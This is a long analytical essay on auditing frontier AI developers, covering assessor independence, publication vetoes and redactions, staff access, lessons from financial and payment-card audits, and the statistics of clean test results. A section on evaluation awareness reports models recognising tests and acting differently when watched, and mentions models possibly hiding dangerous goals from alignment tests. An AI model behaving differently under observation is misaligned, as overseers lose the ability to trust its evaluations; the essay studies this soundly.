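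An honest, careful judgement can still be badly wrong. In a companion study to the laboratory trial, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) forecast that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Hong and colleagues found that 5.2% did. An auditor could have confirmed every forecaster's qualifications and answers, and the forecast would still have been wrong. Readers can see the error only because the forecasters gave a number and someone ran the trial. Companies that call a risk "low" usually give readers no number to compare with later events.

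Auditing can therefore protect readers from a company that misreports its judgement or reaches it carelessly. It protects them much less when everyone involved shares a mistaken belief, as Anthropic and Irregular did about the internet connection.

Claims that can't be rerun aren't always more expensive to check. Gomez and colleagues expect audits of how a company makes decisions to cost less than audits of a model's behaviour, and to stay valid longer, because models and jailbreaks change faster than committees. The costs in this table are rough relative estimates.

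| Claim | Can someone rerun it? | Best evidence | Access needed | Cost of checking | Strongest possible conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate or test score | Yes | A new run with the same model and settings | Model, test items and scoring rule | Low for simple tests, high for long agent tasks | The result holds within an agreed margin |
| Human trial | Only approximately, at great expense | Registered plan, raw data, analysis code and staff interviews | Confidential participant data | Moderate | The team ran the trial as described, and the results follow from the data |
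| Expert testing | In part | Full transcripts, original reports and direct contact with the experts | Sensitive attack material | Moderate | The card fairly describes what these experts found |
| Staff survey | No, because opinions and circumstances change | Questionnaire, original answers and follow-up messages | Confidential staff responses | Low | The card fairly reports what staff answered |
| Training data or procedure | Rarely | Data records, filter logs, code history and samples | Internal systems and trade secrets | High | The company followed the procedure in the cases examined |
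| Safeguards or test conditions | Not for a past period | Configuration records and complete logs, plus direct observation of current systems | All routes to the model and all test environments | Moderate to high | The safeguards or conditions were as described on the dates and routes examined |
| Promise | No | Minutes, budgets, contracts and past decisions | Board and management records | Low | The company intends to keep the promise and has the means |
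| Judgement that risk is low | No | The evidence managers saw, their reasons and any dissent | Unredacted internal discussions | Moderate | The company reached the judgement honestly, under its own rules and with the relevant evidence |

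## Whether the assessor is independent enough

The developer holds the meeting minutes, filter logs, survey answers and unreleased models, and outsiders usually need its permission to see them. The people who know enough to contradict a developer therefore tend to work on terms that the developer helped write.

An assessor's independence depends on who selects and pays it, what it may see, who controls what it publishes, and whether the developer's staff can speak to it freely. An assessor may be independent in only some of these ways. For example, METR takes no money from Anthropic, but Anthropic had the power to block METR's reviews of its risk reports.

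### Who selects and pays the assessor

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring outside evaluators into the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the accord includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and companies still choose their own assessors and negotiate the terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that experts have raised concerns about that choice.

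A company that picks its own assessor may still pick a good one. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose METR, which had already published awkward findings about each of them. But an assessor that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR admits to feeling this pressure. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was hard to defend and not especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't judge what it left out.

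The pressure on METR comes from its need for the companies' cooperation, not from money. METR runs on donations and accepts no payment for assessing risk, though companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic's own definition of independence says an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part, but the operational part is more debatable because its team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's computers.

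Accenture, the consulting firm, is a harder case because Anthropic pays it directly. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it benefits when customers trust the technology. Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

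Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, studies the internal workings of models. It will publish some findings, but its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal may be a sign of independence, but readers of Goodfire's findings should know about the offer.

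### What the assessor may see

Embedded evaluators work inside a company, so they can look for evidence that nobody thought to put in a report. Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. That access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, explains why Anthropic doesn't share model architecture with the six METR evaluators by default. Evaluators also work with Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic considers architecture especially damaging to leak and usually of little relevance to risk. It can approve exceptions. The six are also walled off from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's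 secrets, but it also means the six can't freely ask those colleagues whether something looks wrong.

OpenAI gives each assessor only what it considers necessary for a particular question. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control. They will look at training, evaluations and internal use. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's account of the limits is based largely on announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

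Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project, in which Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and other misbehaviour. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can choose what to prioritise within that run and the agreed access, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR proposed.

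A narrow scope is reasonable if the published conclusion is equally narrow. METR could examine one training run thoroughly and report on that run. OpenAI or its customers would be wrong to then cite the work as an independent assessment of the company, because problems in other runs would have been outside its scope.

Critics therefore compare these terms with Altman's September pledge of "employee-like access". Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily invited four credible assessors but concluded that the programme fell short of the pledge. OpenAI instead links the programme to the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The programme could satisfy the accord's general promise of outside assessment and still break Altman's more specific pledge.

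### Who controls publication

An assessor may find a serious problem but be unable to tell anyone outside the company. The company can prevent publication, or allow it but remove the evidence. The table compares the terms of six assessments in 2026. OpenAI's four assessors have different terms, and the table uses Apollo's to represent them.

| Assessment | Access | Company's power over publication | What the assessor could disclose about redactions |
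|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | Most capable internal models, their raw reasoning and non-public information about their use | No approval of the public report, but each company could redact its own information or withdraw silently | Redactions that METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort and on OpenAI's devices | Public summary only, which OpenAI could redact | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
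| METR's lightweight review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal version of its risk report | Veto and a right to redact any part; Anthropic used neither | Anthropic's rights and the absence of redactions |
| METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, August to October | Extensive data on training, computing and unreleased models; staff interviews | Right to redact any non-public information | That Anthropic had removed most of the most useful evidence |
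| Embedded METR team at Anthropic, announced in October | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No veto; redactions in agreed categories | Whether METR considers the redactions justified, without revealing their content |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November | Selected models, data, monitoring systems and approved staff | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |

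In the February pilot, no company could veto the public report. But METR first wrote each company a private report, and any company could withdraw before approving the release of its information. A company could therefore have read its private report and withdrawn without the public knowing it had taken part. METR also sent all four companies a draft a week before publication to give them notice and invite comments.

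METR and Redwood had deeper access at OpenAI in the summer but less freedom to publish. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Both non-profits said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

Anthropic now divides its evaluators into three tiers. In the first, evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. In the second, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. In the third, they get employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second tier. So far, only METR's embedded team is in the third tier.

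An evaluator's access is a poor guide to its independence, because even evaluators in the first tier may see a great deal. For its pilot review of Anthropic's February risk report, SecureBio received 110 pages of supplementary material and answers to more than 70 follow-up questions over two months, but Anthropic could still have vetoed the review.

Anthropic also has the final say on whether information falls into a category it may redact, as 春夏冬 points out. METR can object in public, but it can't reveal the information to prove its point. METR's October review and its assessment of research acceleration were separate from the embedded team's work, so neither shows how Anthropic will use this power.

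### What redactions cost readers

Outsiders can't tell from a black rectangle whether a company has hidden a recipe for a weapon or an embarrassing test result. A reviewer who has seen the text can tell them which it is, at least in general terms. For its March review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR assessed Anthropic's redactions by four criteria:

- Scope, meaning what kind of information the company removed and how much.
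- Justification, meaning whether METR agreed with the company's stated reasons.
- Balance, meaning whether the redactions fairly weighed the company's legitimate interests against the public's interest in transparency.
- Materiality, meaning whether the hidden text mattered to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

Anthropic removed five passages, four of them to protect intellectual property. METR found that one of those four contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive. Anthropic removed the fifth for "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security to that label. Publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling readers much more about the risk, though METR thought Anthropic could safely release part of one of them.

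METR didn't apply the criteria to information that Anthropic had shared in private messages but never put in the report. This is a serious gap, because some of those messages had led METR to drop or soften objections. A company could pass a redaction review by never putting sensitive facts in the document.

Anthropic could also redact METR's review. It had METR reword one minor objection to reveal less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR disclosed the rewording and said it had no bearing on its major conclusions.

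Anthropic made no cuts to METR's October review, but the redactions in its own August risk report mattered more. METR recommended in the review that Anthropic publish four pieces of information it had removed from the report. Examples of worrying behaviour in the internal version led METR to rate two routes to sabotaging safety research as riskier than the public evidence suggested.

**METR's assessment of research acceleration**, published on November 5, took METR's staff about 11 weeks, during which they examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed employees.

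The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on an index of benchmark scores that Anthropic maintains. METR's overall estimate was about double the earlier pace, but it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times that pace.

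METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. In informal polls, employees said that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these answers little weight because people had put little effort into them and because one person working faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

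Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. thezvi regretted in particular that the company had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that could keep research from accelerating further. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and wasn't confident in the conclusion.

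Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

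McCandlish's reason is plausible, since a precise account of what makes AI research faster would be valuable to every competitor. But researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence he withheld, and other experts might have reached a different estimate from the same data. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

Despite the redactions, METR criticised Anthropic, writing that the company's public August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is some evidence of METR's independence, but it is weaker because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast.

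### Whether staff can speak freely

Assessors can rarely learn from documents which test a developer's staff distrust. An employee can tell them, but may be less willing to if a manager has to approve the conversation. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR's embedded team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. OpenAI is more restrictive and approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation. Under these rules, an employee with a concern about their own manager would have good reason not to raise it.

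Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations.

Apollo also can't publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs, but if it has no access to those logs, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account.

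OpenAI has a fair reason for wanting a rule like this, since an employee may be wrong or may repeat a rumour. Attestation also lets others hold the company to the statement later. But it gives the company a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how this limits its conclusions, which would at least alert readers, though it couldn't tell them what the engineer had said.

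Neither company's terms remove an employee's fear of losing their job. SB 53 protects safety staff who report suspected violations to California's Attorney General, but it is less clear how much the law would help someone who confided in an assessor instead.

### Lessons from auditors paid by their clients

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that some critics compare the new arrangements to conflicts of interest in accounting and would rather governments did the assessments. Companies normally pay the accountants who audit them. The best-known failure of this practice is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so Andersen risked losing more than the audit fee if it upset its client.

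The US Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It banned auditors of public companies from selling many other services to the same clients, made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, and created a board to inspect audit firms. Companies still pay for their audits, which lawmakers evidently thought was tolerable if someone other than management chose the auditor and someone else checked the auditor's work.

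AI assessors have few of these protections. No public body inspects their work as the American board inspects audits, and in most cases the company's management negotiates directly with them. OpenAI has added its own protocols, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which cover conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and dispute resolution. An accounting firm can also withstand losing a client because it has hundreds of others. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an assessor that loses access to one loses a large part of its field.

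Experimental evidence suggests that changing who pays the assessor can help. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes a two-year trial in which auditors were assigned to factories at random and paid from a central pool, and others rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

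The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payments. The rechecks may have mattered just as much. In AI, rechecks would work only for claims that someone can measure or count again, such as a refusal rate or a survey result.

Anthropic supports pooled funding in principle and is discussing with METR and other non-profits whether they could fund some embedded work themselves. A pool would weaken the link between an assessor's income and a company's goodwill, but only if someone other than the company also chose the assessor. It would do little to make METR more independent, because METR already refuses payment and depends on companies for access.

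Brundage and colleagues recommend accrediting assessors. An accrediting body could check an assessor's competence and conflicts of interest, and withdraw approval from one that repeatedly missed obvious problems. But it would need standards, and Anthropic acknowledges that none yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Accreditation also wouldn't require companies to give assessors access.

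Anthropic often compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside the largest banks. A government appoints those examiners, and a bank can't replace them with friendlier ones or decide what they may see. Anthropic, by contrast, invited METR voluntarily and could presumably decline to renew the arrangement. Only a law could give AI assessors the same protection, and even then they would need staff who understood the models.

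*Audit Cards* (Staufer et al., 2025) proposes a standard way to report the circumstances of an AI evaluation, including who did it, what they could access, how they protected its integrity and who reviewed the results. The paper finds that most existing evaluation reports left out important context, such as conflicts of interest and the level of access.

A card of this kind would have been useful beside the invented system card's sentence "Outside experts judged that it gave novices limited help". Readers might have learned from it that the company chose and paid the experts, gave them four days with an earlier version of the model, and kept the right to approve their report. The experts' judgement could still be correct, but few readers would give it the same weight. A company that controls the assessor's contract could also control what the assessor puts on the card, so the assessor's right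 to describe the terms has to be in the contract from the start. Apollo negotiated that right with OpenAI.

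## What a favourable report allows a reader to conclude

Even when a competent assessor chooses its own tests, gets all the access it asks for, publishes freely and finds nothing wrong, readers can conclude too much, because it is easy to read "we found no problem" as "there is no problem". Sceptics of assurance fear that an outside assessor's approval makes this mistake more likely, and that people will then take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

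### When a search finds nothing

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests establish only a lower bound on a model's abilities. A model that breaks into a test system can do at least that much, but one that fails might still succeed with a better prompt, more training or better tools.

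On CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. Project Naptime then put the same model in a better harness, where it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them given several attempts. An assessor could have reported the 5% accurately and still missed most of what the model could do.

Tests that find no dangerous ability provide some evidence that the model lacks one. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that the tests would reveal it 80% of the time if it existed. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 17%. If the tests would reveal it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 44%. Nobody knows which detection rate to use because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, there is no principled way to tell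 whether testers have elicited a model's full abilities.

They are less pessimistic about misuse by people. To assess that risk, assessors have to be better than the likely attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, but they don't have to find everything the model could do. They can get an advantage by testing a version without safety training, or by training the model for the dangerous task. Assessors lose much of that advantage if the company publishes the weights or someone steals them. A model acting on its own aims, however, might use abilities that no human tester had found.

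### No failures in 300 attempts

An assessor sends a model 300 harmful requests and gets no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of this happening in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)^300. That chance is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1%. The assessor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the model gives harmful answers to fewer than about 1% of such requests. A service that received a million of them a month could give almost 10,000 harmful answers without contradicting the perfect test result. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the assessor would need about 30,000 requests without a failure.

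The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 requests were ten rewordings each of 30 questions, and the model treated all rewordings of the same question alike, the assessor would in effect have run only 30 trials, and the limit would be about 9.5%.

Even a very large sample supports conclusions only about requests like those in it. An assessor who used plain English requests can't extend the 1% limit to requests in Welsh, or to requests from an attacker who has spent a month studying the filters. Barnett and Thiergart make the same point about test scores. They argue that a score predicts performance on other questions from the same set, but that real tasks don't come from a standard set.

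### Models that recognise a test

The sample may also be unrepresentative because the model recognises it as a test. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened when evaluators checked whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flatter a user's political views, in a test they themselves called "somewhat clumsy". The model's reply included "I think you're testing me" and a request that they be honest about it. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a larger study, in which researchers from Apollo Research and the MATS training programme used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found that leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations.

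Evaluation awareness isn't limited to frontier models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reproduced it in experiments on 37 open models from seven families. The paper warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that the effect on behaviour depends on what a model believes about the test, and links the belief that a test is about capabilities to compliance. A model that suspects it is being tested might therefore look either safer or more dangerous than it is. If an assessor reports only how often the model mentioned being tested, readers can't tell which way the result is biased.

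A model may also respond differently depending on who the user appears to be. Some coding tools put the user's email address in the text the model reads. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that when models inferred that the user was a well-known AI researcher or worked at certain AI organisations, they could report less confidence in their own behaviour, show less suspicion of potentially harmful requests and reason more often. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that the effects were small on average. They still matter for embedded evaluators, who could get different answers through a company account than a customer would.

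A model may be aware of things it doesn't mention. Jacob Steinhardt, who took part in that research, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones don't. AISI found something similar when evaluators wrote part of a model's answer to see how it would continue. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of insertions that went against its preferences, and never wrongly flagged its own text. But models often drifted back to their usual answer without mentioning the tampering. In a 2026 study, Anthropic chose its main examples from transcripts in which the model didn't mention an evaluation, but acknowledged that this was far from enough.

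The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who has audited about 30 AI companies, wants assessors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it's being watched. Steinhardt objected that random samples of real use don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both are right, so an assessor would want evidence from real use as well as from tests. Neither would fully resolve a doubt like METR's about whether Opus 4.6 could have hidden dangerous goals from Anthropic's alignment tests, because a model might act on such goals only in a situation that hasn't yet come up.

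### Four errors in auditing part of a company

An accurate audit can also mislead readers if it covers the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this happens when an auditor examines only part of a company.

An auditor may examine only the most visible or best-behaved system. AI companies run many others, including research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A favourable report on the public chatbot can be correct even if one of these other systems is much more dangerous.

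After the audit, the company may change the system without changing the weights that the auditor tested. It might connect a new tool, relax a filter or send some users' requests to another model. The auditor may also have tested a trial set-up that never matched the public system.

Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A model may refuse a harmful request in one chat but help with the same project when someone spreads it across several chats, or when software links many small steps into a long task. Conversely, strong controls can make a system low-risk even if the model inside it is dangerous.

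Finally, the auditor may check the security of a company's public service but not of its stored weights. A company can protect the service with passwords, usage limits and monitoring while leaving the weights exposed, and a thief who copied them could run the model without any of those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have already had research secrets stolen.

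They conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the main unit of analysis. That makes sense for a regulator worried about catastrophe, but it won't answer every reader's question. If a bank connects an audited model to its payment system, the bank would have to test that system itself. Even a perfect audit of the developer couldn't establish that the bank's system is safe, because the bank's instructions, data and tools didn't exist when the auditor did the tests.

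### What happened with payment cards

Sceptics sometimes cite payment-card security as a warning. Companies that handle card payments must meet a common standard, PCI DSS, and sceptics say that criminals broke into companies that had passed their assessments. They usually cite Verizon, which both assesses companies against the standard and investigates breaches.

Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report* states that in nearly 300 card breaches Verizon investigated between 2010 and 2016, no company was fully compliant at the time of the breach. Its *2018 Payment Security Report* extends the finding by another year. But a company that wasn't compliant when it was breached may have passed an earlier assessment, and the reports' executive summaries don't give the number that had.

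Earlier figures suggest that many victims hadn't met the standard. SANS Internet Storm Center's *The 2010 Verizon Data Breach Report is Out* (2010) reports that 79% of the victims in Verizon's 2010 breach report that had to meet the standard had not achieved compliance. Out-Law's *174 million records compromised in 855 data breach incidents last year* (2012) puts the figure at 96% for breaches in 2011. At most a minority of these victims could have met the standard before the breach.

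The record may even favour the standard. Prince (2010) reported in *Verizon: PCI-Compliant Businesses See Fewer Data Breaches* that breached companies were 50% less likely to be compliant than Verizon's ordinary clients. But the comparison can't show how much protection compliance gave. The standard involves more than 400 test procedures, and investigators who know a break-in happened will probably find at least one failure.

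Verizon's reports are better evidence that compliance doesn't last. Nearly half of the companies that passed fell out of compliance within a year. In one example, a company keeps card data on a separate part of its network but has no procedure for checking the separation after it opens a branch or installs a Wi-Fi router. The most common network-security failure that investigators found after breaches was poor separation, which led companies to misjudge which systems the standard covered. Passing means only that the assessor found no evidence of non-compliance, typically over a week or two. An AI company can change its product much faster than a shop changes its network, so a favourable report on a model could go out of date even sooner.

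### A statement with limits

Supporters of assurance can accept nearly all of this and still argue that a limited conclusion is useful if readers can see its limits. Readers need to know the version, the dates, the assessor's access and methods, what the assessor left out, and which events would make the conclusion invalid. The expiry rule that Brundage and colleagues propose has precedents in aviation and information security.

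The assessor could turn the four sentences of the invented system card into the following statement, which is also invented:

> From January 11 to February 5, 2027, we tested version 4.1 of the model through the company's API, with filters off. We also examined the company's transcripts, logs and approval records. The company paid us and could correct factual errors, but it could not change our conclusions. In our recount of the company's transcripts, the model refused 480 of 500 English requests for help with biological weapons, under the published scoring rule. In our own test, it gave harmful answers to 21 of 300 new requests. This result neither confirms nor refutes the company's figure. The model mentioned a possible test in 12 of our 300 transcripts, and we do not know how it would have answered otherwise. Four of five outside experts rated the model's help to novices at 2 or lower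 on a published five-point scale. The company chose and paid the experts, who had four days with version 4.0. Logs show that the biological filter ran on all public app and API traffic from January 11 to January 31. We did not examine contractor, partner or internal access. The company's managers had these results when they judged the risk to be low, and we give no opinion on whether they were right. These findings do not apply to the product after July 31, 2027, or after any change to its weights, instructions, tools or filters.

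The opening identifies one version, so that readers don't apply the findings to the company's other models. Readers also learn there that the assessor tested the model without the filters customers would normally encounter. The sentences about payment and editing let readers judge the assessor's independence.

The refusal figure is now limited to one kind of request in one language, so a reader worried about cyberattacks or requests in Arabic can see that it doesn't cover them. The assessor keeps the recount and the new test separate because they are sure of the first but not the second. The 12 transcripts show that the model sometimes suspected a test, and the assessor doesn't assume that it had no suspicions in the other 288.

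The experts' ratings replace the word "limited", and readers can look up what a 2 means. They can also see that the experts tested version 4.0, so any conclusion about 4.1 needs evidence that the two versions are similar. The claim "active at launch" now covers two routes and a period of three weeks. It excludes contractor access, so an assessor who had overlooked a gap like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms could still have signed it truthfully, and a careful reader would know to ask about that route.

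The last sentence of the original changes the most. The assessor can confirm who made the judgement and what information they had, but doesn't endorse it because there are no agreed criteria for "low". A company that paid for an audit might find this disappointing, but it could get a stronger conclusion by publishing a threshold that someone can test.

The expiry date applies only to conclusions about the current product, since the recount will still be correct in ten years. It is harder to decide which events should end the statement's validity. If every small change to a filter counts, the statement could expire within days, but if only new weights count, it could remain valid after the safeguards it describes are no longer in place. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review. They suggest checking governance once or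 twice a year, reviewing major releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring fast-changing settings continuously.

An expiry rule also works only if readers learn that the statement has expired. The company would have to report changes to the assessor, who could post the current status on a public page. Otherwise, someone with an old PDF would have no way to know. The contract should also prohibit the company from quoting "480 of 500" in an advertisement without including the assessor's less flattering result beside it.
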